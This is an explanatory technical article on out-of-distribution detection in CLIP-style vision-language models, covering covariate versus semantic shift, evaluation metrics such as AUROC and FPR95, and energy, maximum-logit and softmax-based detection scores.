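# Out-of-distribution detection in vision-language models under covariate and semantic shift

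## Two kinds of shift and why a detector must tell them apart

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input falls outside the data that a machine-learning model's users intend it to handle. When an image classifier receives such an input, the system usually withholds the answer and passes the image to a person. Researchers first studied the problem in classifiers that learn a fixed set of classes from labelled photographs. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, changed the problem because a user can give them a new set of classes by typing the names.

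An image can be unusual in two ways that call for different responses. It may show one of the named classes in an unfamiliar style, in which case the classifier should still answer. Or it may show something that none of the names covers, in which case any answer the classifier gives will be wrong. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an ideal detector should tolerate reasonable variation within the known classes and still reject whatever is new in meaning or structure. The main difficulty is doing both at once, since a detector that reacts to small differences tends to react to harmless ones too.

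### How CLIP classifies an image

Much of the research, including papers from 2025 and 2026, builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP's two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million image-text pairs pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

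To classify with it, a user writes a list of K class names (the label list) and puts each name into a sentence such as "a photo of a boxer". The sentence matters more than one might think. On its own, "boxer" could as well mean an athlete as a breed of dog, and a prompt that adds that the boxer is a type of pet settles the question. The text encoder $g$ turns each prompt $t_j$ into a vector, the image encoder $f$ does the same for the image $x$, and dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. The inner product of two such normalised vectors is their cosine similarity:

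$$s_j = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_j)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_j)\rVert}$$

The class with the highest $s_j$ is the prediction. To get probabilities, one divides the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ and applies the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

CLIP's similarities for different classes tend to lie close together, so the temperature strongly affects the class probabilities. For example, if the similarities were 0.30 for "boxer", 0.25 for "beagle" and 0.24 for "pug", $\tau = 1$ would give the boxer a probability of about 35%, hardly more than an even three-way split. With $\tau = 0.01$, the smallest value that CLIP's training procedure allows, the boxer would get about 99%.

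Now suppose the photo shows a wolf, and the similarities are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21. None of the three breeds fits well, but the softmax only compares the listed classes with one another, so at $\tau = 0.01$ it still gives "boxer" about 84%. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021), an early attempt to solve this problem, pointed out that CLIP in its original form cannot reject an image. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, illustrate the same failure with a tree that the model labels a bird. An OOD detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold, which the user typically sets so that about 95% of ordinary images of known classes pass.

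### Covariate shift and semantic shift

If a label list of dog breeds includes "boxer" but has no entry for wolves, a photo of a boxer is an in-distribution (ID) image, a pencil sketch of a boxer is a case of covariate shift, and a photo of a wolf is a case of semantic shift.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the standard definitions. Write $P_{tr}$ for the distribution of the training data and $P_{te}$ for that of the test data, with $x$ an image and $y$ its label. Under covariate shift the images change while the relation of image to label stays fixed:

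$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$$

Under covariate shift, the test images may be pencil sketches, which are rare or absent in the training photos, but the correct label for a sketched boxer is still "boxer". Under semantic shift, none of the test labels appear in training, $Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$. When CLIP is used without training on the task, the label list replaces $Y_{tr}$, and a reference set of ordinary photographs must replace the training images.

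The two kinds of shift are clearly distinct in how they affect labels, but their effects on images overlap. Averly and Chao note in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that semantic shift changes $P(x)$ as well as $P(y)$, since photos of wolves are also images that a collection of dog photos lacks. A detector receives only $x$. If it measures only how unusual $x$ is, a high score could mean either a sketch of a dog or a photo of a wolf, and the detector cannot tell which.

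The field's terminology is inconsistent. *ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the sketch "closed-set OOD" and the wolf "open-set OOD", while other papers call the sketch "covariate-shifted ID". Plainer terms are "covariate-shifted image" for the sketch and "unseen-class image" for the wolf.

A class counts as "unseen" here if it is missing from the task's label list, even if the model encountered it in pretraining. A classifier trained from scratch on dog breeds has had no wolves in its training data, but CLIP almost certainly has, because OpenAI gathered its pretraining pairs with search terms that covered every concept in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its class names. Ming and colleagues therefore define the known classes by the classification task rather than the pretraining data. *NegRefine* (2025) follows the same convention, and its detector takes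 only the image, the label list and CLIP as inputs. With the same model, the same wolf photo is an unseen-class image for one user and an ID image for another whose list includes "wolf".

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that categories are the wrong basis altogether for defining OOD in vision-language models. These models learn from open-ended web data that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, so nobody can verify that a category is new to them. The paper proposes counting an object as OOD if the model has probably learned its meaning only weakly, either because the object is incidental to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form. The objection seems right against the claim that a model has never seen a wolf. It is weaker against a definition of OOD relative to a list of categories, because checking whether "wolf" is on the list requires no access to the training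 data. The paper's definition concerns what a model perceives badly rather than what falls outside a given application.

### What each mistake costs

| Image | Shift | Wanted action | The mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a boxer | none | classify | rejecting it, which sends an easy image to a person |
| Sketch of a boxer | covariate | classify | rejecting it, which discards an answer that may well be right |
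| Photo of a wolf | semantic | reject | accepting it, which gives a wolf the name of a dog breed |

The harm in rejecting the sketch depends on how well the model classifies sketches. Averly and Chao measured accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as paintings and cartoons. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet photos correctly classified 24.1% of the sketches and 36.2% of the renditions, while the largest CLIP model they tested (ViT-L/14) correctly classified 59.6% and 87.7%. A detector that rejects every odd-looking image loses fairly few correct answers with ResNet-50, since most of its answers on these images are wrong. With the large CLIP model, the same detector discards almost 88 correct answers for every 100 renditions, even though tolerance for changes of style is one of the main reasons to use CLIP. Accepting every image is also unsafe, because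 the CLIP model would still mislabel about 40 of every 100 sketches and every wolf.

Medical imaging shows why the distinction matters outside benchmarks. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built a test for a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one regional image bank. The system should still read chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines, even though they look different, but bone X-rays from another dataset should go to a human. A detector that rejects every X-ray from a new machine restricts the system to the equipment that produced its training images, while one that accepts everything lets the system give a COVID-19 result for an X-ray of a hand.

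Yang, Zhou and Liu complained that existing work either left covariate-shifted images out of the test or counted them as OOD. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still counts them as OOD in one test with CLIP. ImageNet is the known data, and the detector should flag images from ImageNet-Sketch and from ImageNet-A, a set of photos that classifiers tend to get wrong, although every class in those two sets is on ImageNet's own list. Success in this test would count as failure in the X-ray case. The convention also makes a detector look worse when its underlying model copes better with a change of style. When Averly and Chao tried to reject renditions by their largest softmax probability, at a threshold that let 95% of ordinary photos through, the detector accepted 71.6% of the renditions with the ResNet-50 and 96.1% with the large CLIP model.

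### Rejecting whatever the model gets wrong

So far the aim has been new-class detection, which means accepting an image if its class is on the list and rejecting it otherwise. Averly and Chao argue for a different aim, failure detection, under which the detector should reject exactly those images that the classifier would misclassify. The target for an image with true label $y$ and prediction $f(x)$ is +1 (accept) if $f(x) = y$ and −1 (reject) if not. The target is −1 for every image from an unseen class, because the classifier can only output listed names. Images from known classes can have either target, even when they are ordinary ID photos. If the model mistakes a boxer for a bullmastiff, the detector should reject that photo and send it to a person too.

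These aims lead to very different decisions on the same images. A mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) named 48.2% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, or 482 out of every 1,000 sketches. A perfect new-class detector would accept all 1,000, including the 518 the model gets wrong, because none shows a new class. A perfect failure detector would accept the 482 and reject the 518. A perfect detector of anything unusual would reject all 1,000, including the 482 the model gets right.

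Failure detection has a lot in its favor, because a wrong name harms someone who relies on the output whether an odd drawing style or a missing class caused it. The proposal also explains the older disagreement over sketches. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images is correct if the classifier gets every one wrong, and accepting them all is correct if it gets every one right, but real models get some right and some wrong. Lin and colleagues report that research has been moving toward failure detection.

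One drawback is that the correct answer now depends on the classifier. If a stronger model classifies the same sketch correctly, the answer changes from "reject" to "accept", so a detector's results are hard to interpret without knowing which classifier it was paired with. New-class detection doesn't have this problem. It also serves purposes that failure detection doesn't, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky name two: collecting data on new categories, and continual learning, in which a system keeps adding classes after deployment. Mixing wolves with badly drawn boxers among the rejected images makes both tasks harder, because the wolves need a new class while the drawings need a better model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends this reasoning by treating each type of image corruption as a separate family, on the grounds that risks and remedies differ even within covariate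 shift.

The choice of aim affects which methods look good. Averly and Chao found that the plain largest softmax probability was generally best at catching misnamed images of known classes, whether ordinary or covariate-shifted, while no method was consistently best on unseen classes. Zhu and colleagues set two goals, accuracy on covariate-shifted images (OOD generalisation) and rejection of unseen classes (OOD detection), and measure them separately. On that view, the 518 misnamed sketches are errors to fix by improving the classifier. This works as a research programme, but someone deploying today's classifier will still receive those 518 wrong names in the meantime.

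### Where the boundary is unclear

Even when the agreed aim is to detect new classes, it isn't always obvious which images belong to one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of showing a cat to a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". This counts as semantic shift because "cat" is not one of its classes. But the classifier may well have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an animal of unfamiliar appearance and the shift is covariate. When Yang and colleagues chose new classes to test against ImageNet, they dealt with this problem by finding the most general boundary that would still separate the known classes and excluding any candidate that fell on the known side of it.

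With CLIP the definition is somewhat firmer, since the user wrote "dog" and the word does not cover cats. The similarities can still reflect a broader class, such as animals. A cat photo should match "a photo of a dog" much better than "a photo of a vehicle", and a softmax with a small temperature turns that gap into a near-certain prediction of "dog". Adding other animals to the label list would make the cat less likely to be classified as a dog.

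Class names also nest and overlap. One established set of supposedly new classes for ImageNet contains "pastry dough", although "dough" is among ImageNet's thousand classes. Violas and violins are different classes, but human labellers can hardly tell them apart in a photo. The X-ray benchmark puts CT scans of COVID patients in new classes, though one could fairly describe them as the known disease imaged by another kind of machine. Averly and Chao observe that a covariate shift can become a semantic one if the label combines style and class, so that "sketch of a boxer" is its own class.

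A detector can't always separate the two kinds of shift by ignoring appearance and attending only to meaning, because some classes are defined by their appearance. Liu and colleagues use the example of a basket, which is a known class, and a bucket, which isn't. A bucket differs from a basket mainly in the texture of its body, and texture is also among the first things to change when somebody draws the basket in pencil.

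## How detection is measured when both shifts are present

From here on, a higher score means that an image is more likely to show a known class. Detection metrics measure how well a detector's scores separate the images it should accept from those it should reject. When the test includes covariate-shifted images, the result also depends on whether they count as images to accept or reject, and on how many there are.

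### AUROC and FPR95

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of known images that the detector accepts against the share of unseen-class images that it accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a random image the detector should accept, $x^+$, scores above a random image it should reject, $x^-$, with ties counting half:

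$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x^+) > S(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(S(x^+) = S(x^-)\big)$$

A perfect score gets 100% and a random one 50%. A result far below 50% means the score carries information but ranks the images in reverse.

FPR95 uses the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of the images it should accept. It is the share of the images it should reject that the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

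The two measures can disagree about which score is better. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested CLIP on ImageNet against the unseen classes of ImageNet-OOD. The paper reports an AUROC of 78.33% for the largest softmax probability and 76.77% for energy, a score that adds up the match with all listed classes. Energy had the better (lower) FPR95, at 79.12% compared with 80.98%. AUROC averages over every threshold, including impractical ones that would reject half of all dog photos, while FPR95 uses only one threshold.

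Neither number depends on how common unseen classes are in deployment. Suppose FPR95 is 30% and one image in 100 shows a wolf, an unseen class, while the rest show dogs. Out of 1,000 images, the detector accepts three wolves and about 940 dogs. If half the images show wolves, it accepts 150 wolves and 475 dogs, so almost a quarter of the classifier's labels are wrong even if it labels every dog correctly.

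Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive when computing FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, treats unseen-class images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of known-class images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unseen-class ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 generally isn't, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

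### Which images to compare

With ID, covariate-shifted and unseen-class images in the test, there are four comparisons worth making:

| Should score higher | Should score lower | AUROC of an ideal new-class detector |
|---|---|---|
| ID | unseen-class | 100% |
| covariate-shifted | unseen-class | 100% |
| ID and covariate-shifted together | unseen-class | 100% |
| ID | covariate-shifted | about 50% (neither should score higher) |

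The standard test, which is still common, measures how well a method separates in-distribution (ID) images from images of unseen classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) uses this test for its main comparison of methods, with no covariate-shifted images among the known classes.

Its weakness is that unseen-class images usually look different as well, so a detector can do well by reacting to appearance alone. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and built a score from the means and standard deviations of its first layer's outputs, which capture an image's style and very little of its content. This style score reached an AUROC of 99.79% against notMNIST, a set of letters. It averaged 99.96% against photos and textures, and on these averages it beat every proper detector in the comparison.

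Comparing ID with covariate-shifted images directly tests whether a score responds to covariate shift. If the aim is to detect new classes, a photo and a sketch of a boxer are equally acceptable, and neither should tend to score higher. An AUROC near 50% is therefore a good sign, but only if the AUROC against unseen classes is high, since a random score also gets 50%. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that the two groups have the same spread of scores. If half the sketches scored above every photo and the other half below every photo, AUROC would be exactly 50%, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the photos would reject half the sketches.

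### Pooling the known images

Full-spectrum detection, which Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced, uses the third comparison. It pools ID and covariate-shifted images as the set the detector should accept, and counts only images of unseen classes as OOD.

The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the first two comparisons. Let the pool hold $n_I$ ID images and $n_C$ covariate-shifted ones. A random image from the pool is an ID image with probability $w = n_I/(n_I+n_C)$, in which case it beats a random unseen-class image with probability $A_I$. Otherwise it is covariate-shifted and wins with probability $A_C$. Hence

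$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_I + (1-w)\,A_C$$

If $A_I$ is 90% and $A_C$ is 70%, the pooled value is 80% when the groups are equally large and 86% when four in five of the images are ID. The detector is the same in both cases, so the six-point difference comes entirely from the mix of test images.

The identity can also be applied in reverse, which is useful because many papers report only the pooled number. OpenOOD v1.5 starts from 45,000 ImageNet photos and adds three covariate-shifted sets: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), all the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2 (photos that other researchers collected later by a similar procedure). The unseen classes are split into a "near" group, which is hard to detect, and an easier "far" group. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report that the largest softmax probability scores 76.02%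 against the near group in the standard test and 60.79% in the full-spectrum test. Most of the methods they tried lost more than ten points.

Taking ImageNet-R at 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 at 10,000, ID photos make up 47% of the pool, and a pooled score of 60.79% implies an $A_C$ of about 47%. This detection score therefore does slightly worse than chance on covariate-shifted images. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into a two-level hierarchy, fell from 72.85% on ordinary photos to 66.17% on the pool, and the same calculation puts its $A_C$ at about 60%. Compared with the first score, MOS is three points behind on ordinary photos and thirteen ahead on shifted ones. The pooled figures also put MOS ahead, but they understate the difference on the images that full-spectrum detection was meant to test.

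The distortion is larger when most of the known images are shifted. The digit benchmark of Yang, Zhou and Liu pools 10,000 MNIST digits with 35,330 from house numbers (SVHN) and postal codes (USPS), so 78% of the known images are covariate-shifted. Energy's AUROC against notMNIST was 99.67% in the standard test and 25.49% with the pool. If the network was the same in both tests, $A_C$ was only about 4.5%, meaning that a notMNIST letter almost always scored as more in-distribution than a digit from SVHN or USPS. Adding the shifted digits also reversed the ranking of energy and SEM, Yang, Zhou and Liu's own score, which tries to cancel out style. In the standard test, energy averaged 99.49% on the near sets and SEM 93.85%. With the pool, energy averaged 31.56% and SEM 88.47%.

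"Full-spectrum AUROC" doesn't really measure the same quantity across benchmarks, because the share of shifted images differs so much (53% in OpenOOD v1.5, 78% for the digits). The remedy is to report results on clean and covariate-shifted data separately, as *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) does. With a small vision transformer, the energy score had an AUROC of 84.83% on clean data and 61.20% under heavy corruption, averaged over 15 corruption types and five sets of unseen classes.

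The OpenOOD v1.5 comparison is limited for CLIP because few of its detectors work without a trained classifier. With two that do, Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP rejected the far group substantially better than a supervised network with the same architecture, in both the standard and the full-spectrum test. Results on the near group were mixed.

### Where the threshold comes from

FPR95 needs a threshold, and pooling moves it. Take an invented test with 100 images in each group and one fixed set of scores:

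| Threshold accepts | ID accepted | Covariate-shifted accepted | Unseen-class accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of the 100 ID images | 95 | 60 | 30 |
| 190 of the 200 known images | 99 | 91 | 70 |
| 95 of the 100 covariate-shifted images | 100 | 95 | 80 |

FPR95 is 30% when the threshold is set on ID images alone. It rises to 70% when the threshold is set on the pool, because the threshold has to drop a long way before enough of the sketches pass. Both numbers correctly describe the same detector. At the first threshold, the detector also rejects 40 sketches, which the 30% doesn't count. The lower threshold accepts most of them.

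Even the pooled threshold affects the groups unequally, since nine of the ten known images it rejects are covariate-shifted. If the test had 400 ID images and 100 shifted sketches with the same score distributions, fewer sketches would be needed to make up the 95%, so the threshold would be higher and the detector would reject a larger share of the sketches.

FPR95 in this form is not a weighted average of its parts. The average of 30% and 80% is 55%, well below 70%. Under the OpenOOD v1.5 convention it would be a weighted average, because the threshold depends only on the unseen-class images and doesn't change when sketches are added to the known side. Suppose the threshold that rejects 95 of the 100 unseen-class images also rejects 28 of 100 ID images and 75 of 100 shifted ones. The pooled figure is then 103 out of 200, or 51.5%, halfway between 28% and 75%.

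### Grouping images by whether the classifier is right

All of this assumes that the detector should accept every image of a known class. Averly and Chao instead favour failure detection, in which the detector should accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly. Their model-specific protocol runs the classifier first and splits the test images into five groups: correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, correctly and incorrectly classified covariate-shifted images, and unseen-class images. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the correctly classified ID images, and report results for the other groups separately.

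This threshold is stricter than the usual one. Misnamed ID images tend to have low scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of *all* ID images must be low enough to accept many of them, and it also accepts unseen-class images with similar scores. Averly and Chao found that every score they tested rejected more unseen-class images with the stricter threshold, and that the largest softmax probability improved most. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the share of plant and animal photos from unseen classes (the iNaturalist set) that this score accepted fell from 62.7% to 39.3%. The stricter threshold also rejects more ID images, but the model had misnamed most of the additional ones.

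For covariate-shifted images, they measure detection with $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of accepted images that are correctly named, and recall $R$ is the share of correctly named images that the detector accepts. They report that $F_1$ rises with the classifier's accuracy on shifted images, and conclude that when a classifier handles the shift better, its errors are also easier to detect.

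However, part of that trend follows from the definition of $F_1$. A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy $a$, so its $F_1$ is $2a/(1+a)$. For the largest CLIP model on renditions, where $a$ is 87.7%, accepting everything would score 93.4%. The ResNet-50 version names 60.6% of renditions correctly, so accepting everything would score 75.5%. The largest softmax probability scored 80.3%, an improvement of 4.8 points. Comparing $F_1$ across classifiers without this baseline mostly shows which classifier is more accurate.

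The change of aim also changes the ideal AUROC for separating ID from covariate-shifted images. If a perfect failure detector gives all correct answers the same score and all wrong answers the same lower score, its AUROC is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a_I - a_C)$, where $a_I$ and $a_C$ are the model's accuracies on ID and covariate-shifted images. A ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photos and 24% of sketches correctly, so the ideal AUROC for that model is about 76%, and an AUROC of 50% would indicate a fault in the detector.

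### When shifted images count as OOD

A third protocol treats covariate-shifted images as inputs to reject, so an ideal detector would get 100%, while a full-spectrum detector should get 50%. The 2025 paper on logit distributions uses this protocol for its covariate-shift test and also tests the same methods on unseen classes, so readers can compare each method's results on both shifts. Its proposed score, LogitGap, measures how much higher the best match scores than the others.

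In the covariate-shift experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on one or four ImageNet photos per class and asked it to flag images from three covariate-shifted sets. With one photo per class, adding LogitGap to a fine-tuning method called ID-Like raised the average AUROC from 79.82% to 81.11%. The paper counts this as a gain, but it is a small loss for anyone who wants shifted images of known classes accepted, as in full-spectrum detection. Images of unseen classes should be flagged under either aim, and on these the same addition raised AUROC from 71.40% to 78.48%. Someone who wants full-spectrum detection might well accept the small loss for this larger gain, although the model still separates ImageNet photos from shifted images slightly more reliably than from images of new classes.

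Whether more training data helps also depends on the aim. Going from one photo per class to four lowered ID-Like's AUROC on the shifted sets from 79.82% to 74.73%. The researchers treat this as a deterioration and suspect that the fine-tuned model generalises so well that it becomes overconfident on the shifted images. Under the full-spectrum aim, a smaller gap between photos and sketches is desirable, but here the AUROC against unseen classes also fell, from 71.40% to 67.53%.

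### Accuracy on the images that get through

A new-class detector gets full credit for accepting a sketch of a known class even when the classifier mislabels it, so a system could in principle have a perfect full-spectrum AUROC and mislabel every sketch. Reports of detection results on covariate-shifted images should therefore include classification accuracy on the same images.

With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photos, Averly and Chao's mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) accepted 837 of every 1,000 sketches, which looks fairly good under the full-spectrum aim. But the same model names only 482 of every 1,000 sketches correctly, so at least 355 of the 837 it accepted were misnamed.

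OpenOOD v1.5 reports accuracy but also pools it across ID and shifted images. The ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 76.18% on ID photos to 54.35% on the full-spectrum pool, which implies roughly 35% on the shifted images alone. Zhu and colleagues object that the benchmark doesn't make improving this accuracy a main goal. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes an ensemble of classifiers for OOD detection, argues more broadly that researchers typically test CLIP within its "comfort zone" and overlook accuracy entirely.

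Accuracy and detection do not always improve together, so both need to be measured. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of altering the training images to make a network more robust. One of them, AugMix, raised the ResNet-50's full-spectrum accuracy from 54.35% to 57.46% and the near-group AUROC of the SHE score from 61.21% to 69.66%. Another, PixMix, raised accuracy almost as much, to 57.27%, but the AUROC of a different score, GradNorm, fell from 62.70% to 61.07% on the near group and from 83.49% to 70.00% on the far group.

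### Thresholds in use

FPR95 is also a problem for anyone deploying a detector because the benchmark computes the threshold from the test images. A user has to choose the threshold beforehand, usually from ordinary photos, and keep it when the images change.

How well a detection threshold holds depends on the shift. Averly and Chao set a threshold for CLIP ViT-B/16 that passes 95% of ordinary ImageNet photos. It passed 94.8% of the newer photos in ImageNet-V2 and 94.1% of renditions, both close to the 95% target. But it passed only 83.7% of sketches, so it rejected more than three times the planned 5%. Testing on renditions alone would have made this threshold look safe. With the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, only 65.7% of sketches passed.

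AUROC does not show whether a threshold set on the original images still works after a covariate shift. If a new camera lowered every image's score by the same amount, for known and unseen classes alike, the ranking within the new images and their AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would reject far more of them.

OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images for tuning, an improvement on earlier work that tuned detectors on the test set. But its full-spectrum benchmark adds covariate-shifted images only to the test set, so the validation set contains only ordinary ImageNet photos and unseen-class images. A user who expects sketches can choose a better threshold by including some in the validation set, although the detector will then accept more unseen-class images, such as the wolves in the invented example. This helps only with the kinds of shift that the user thought to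 collect. The user must also guess how common they will be, since a validation set with few sketches gives a threshold close to the one from photos alone.

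## Energy and softmax scores computed from image-text similarities

CLIP computes one similarity for each of the K classes on the label list, and a detection score reduces these to a single number. The usual scores are the largest similarity, the largest softmax probability and the energy. They mostly rank easy images alike, but they can rank a sketch of a known class very differently, because adding the same amount to every similarity changes the largest similarity and the energy but not the softmax probabilities.

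### Energy in a trained classifier

Energy scores come from ordinary image classifiers. Such a classifier outputs K numbers called logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and softmax turns them into class probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, reinterpreted these logits using energy-based models, which assign low energy to combinations that fit the data and high energy to those that don't. If an image $x$ with label $y$ has energy $E(x,y)$, the probability of the label is

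$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. This is the softmax formula with $E(x,y) = -z_y(x)$. The denominator then gives an energy for the image alone:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)/T}$$

The detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score, so a higher score still means the input is more likely to belong to a known class. It needs no retraining because the model already computes the logits.

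With $T = 1$, the largest softmax probability and the energy are related by

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = E(x) + \max_j z_j(x)$$

Images of known classes tend to have a large top logit and a low energy, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The softmax probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.99 for a house number from SVHN, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

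Across six sets of unseen-class images, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% for the CIFAR-10 network. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on textures and house numbers. Energy nevertheless became a standard final step for ordinary classifiers. *Catalyst* (2026) describes four methods (ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE) that alter the network's internal computation before applying the energy score.

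### The link to density

The theoretical case for energy is that it tracks how probable an image is. Suppose the logits define a joint distribution over images and labels, $p(x,y) = e^{z_y(x)}/Z$. Summing over the labels gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) points out that the constant $Z$ is the same for every image, so ranking images by negative energy gives the same order as ranking them by $p(x)$.

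Interpreting the energy score as a density assumes a joint distribution over images and labels, which ordinary classifier training doesn't fit. The training loss for a labelled image is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which at $T = 1$ equals $E(x,y) - E(x)$. Adding a number $a(x)$ to all K logits of each image leaves the class probabilities and the loss unchanged, but multiplies $p(x)$ by $e^{a(x)}$ before normalisation. Two networks with identical predictions and losses could therefore imply very different densities.

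Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of known images, because it raises the correct label's logit, which dominates the sum. Their results suggest that this often happens in practice, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, because for a fixed $E(x,y)$, the loss falls as $E(x)$ rises.

Even an accurate density would only measure how unusual an image is, so it would give low values to both a sketched boxer and a wolf. Separately, Liu and colleagues note that deep generative models trained to estimate density can assign high likelihood to OOD images.

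Interpreting energy as density is even harder to justify for CLIP, because the user writes the label list after training. Adding "wolf" to the list raises the supposed density of wolf photos relative to dog photos, even though the model and the photos haven't changed. It is safer to interpret CLIP's energy as a measure of how well an image matches the label list overall.

### Maximum logit, energy and MCM for CLIP

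To apply these scores to CLIP, one replaces the logit $z_j$ with the scaled similarity $s_j/\tau$:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_j \frac{s_j}{\tau}, \qquad -E(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}, \qquad S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The first score is the maximum logit, which ranks images exactly as the largest cosine similarity does. This version of energy omits the factor $T$ in front of the logarithm, which does not change the ranking at a fixed temperature. The last score is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced.

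The earlier identity now reads

$$-E(x) = S_{\text{max}}(x) - \log S_{\text{MCM}}(x)$$

Since MCM lies between $1/K$ and 1, negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$. For ImageNet's thousand classes, this limit is 6.9, or 0.069 in cosine similarity at CLIP's own temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, and an image reaches it only if it matches every class equally well. At an MCM of 0.6, the difference is 0.51, or about 0.005 in cosine similarity. Negative energy is therefore close to the maximum logit at this temperature.

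When two images have the same best match, energy gives the higher score to the one whose class is less certain, which is usually the opposite of what detecting unseen classes requires. This may explain why, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the maximum logit beat energy on both AUROC and FPR95 in all eight zero-shot tests of a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16). With ImageNet as the known data, the average AUROC was 76.96% for the maximum logit, 74.80% for energy and 77.15% for MCM.

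*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) still uses energy for CLIP, computing it from logits that combine the frozen model with a fine-tuned copy in four channels. The paper argues that a known image accumulates support for its correct class across the channels, while an unseen image that looks known in only one channel rarely keeps high combined logits across the class set. The argument about channels is reasonable, but it applies equally to the maximum combined logit. Adding the other classes, as energy does, matters only when several of them score close to the best, and then it raises the score of an ambiguous image.

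### What the temperature changes

Changing the temperature $\tau$ never changes which class CLIP predicts, but it can reverse the order in which a detector ranks two images. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) notes that CLIP's pretraining resulted in $\tau = 0.01$.

Write $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ for the largest and second-largest similarities and $\bar{s}$ for the average over all classes. When $\tau$ is small, only the closest competitor matters:

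$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{(1)} - s_{(2)})/\tau}}$$

When $\tau$ is large compared with the differences between similarities, the exponentials are nearly linear and all classes count equally:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{(1)} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

The softmax score ranks images by the difference between their highest and second-highest similarities when the temperature is small, and between their highest and average similarities when it is large. CLIP's similarities typically differ by 0.1 to 0.2, so $\tau = 1$ is a large temperature.

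Suppose the class list contains both "boxer" and "bullmastiff", which look alike. A boxer photo might have similarities of 0.30, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.18, and a photo of an unseen class 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. At $\tau = 0.01$ the boxer gets an MCM of 0.73 and the unseen image 0.83, so the detector wrongly ranks the unseen image as more in-distribution. At $\tau = 1$ the scores are 0.264 and 0.256, which are in the right order but much closer together. Near-ties between the top classes should be common on a list like ImageNet's, which has many dog breeds.

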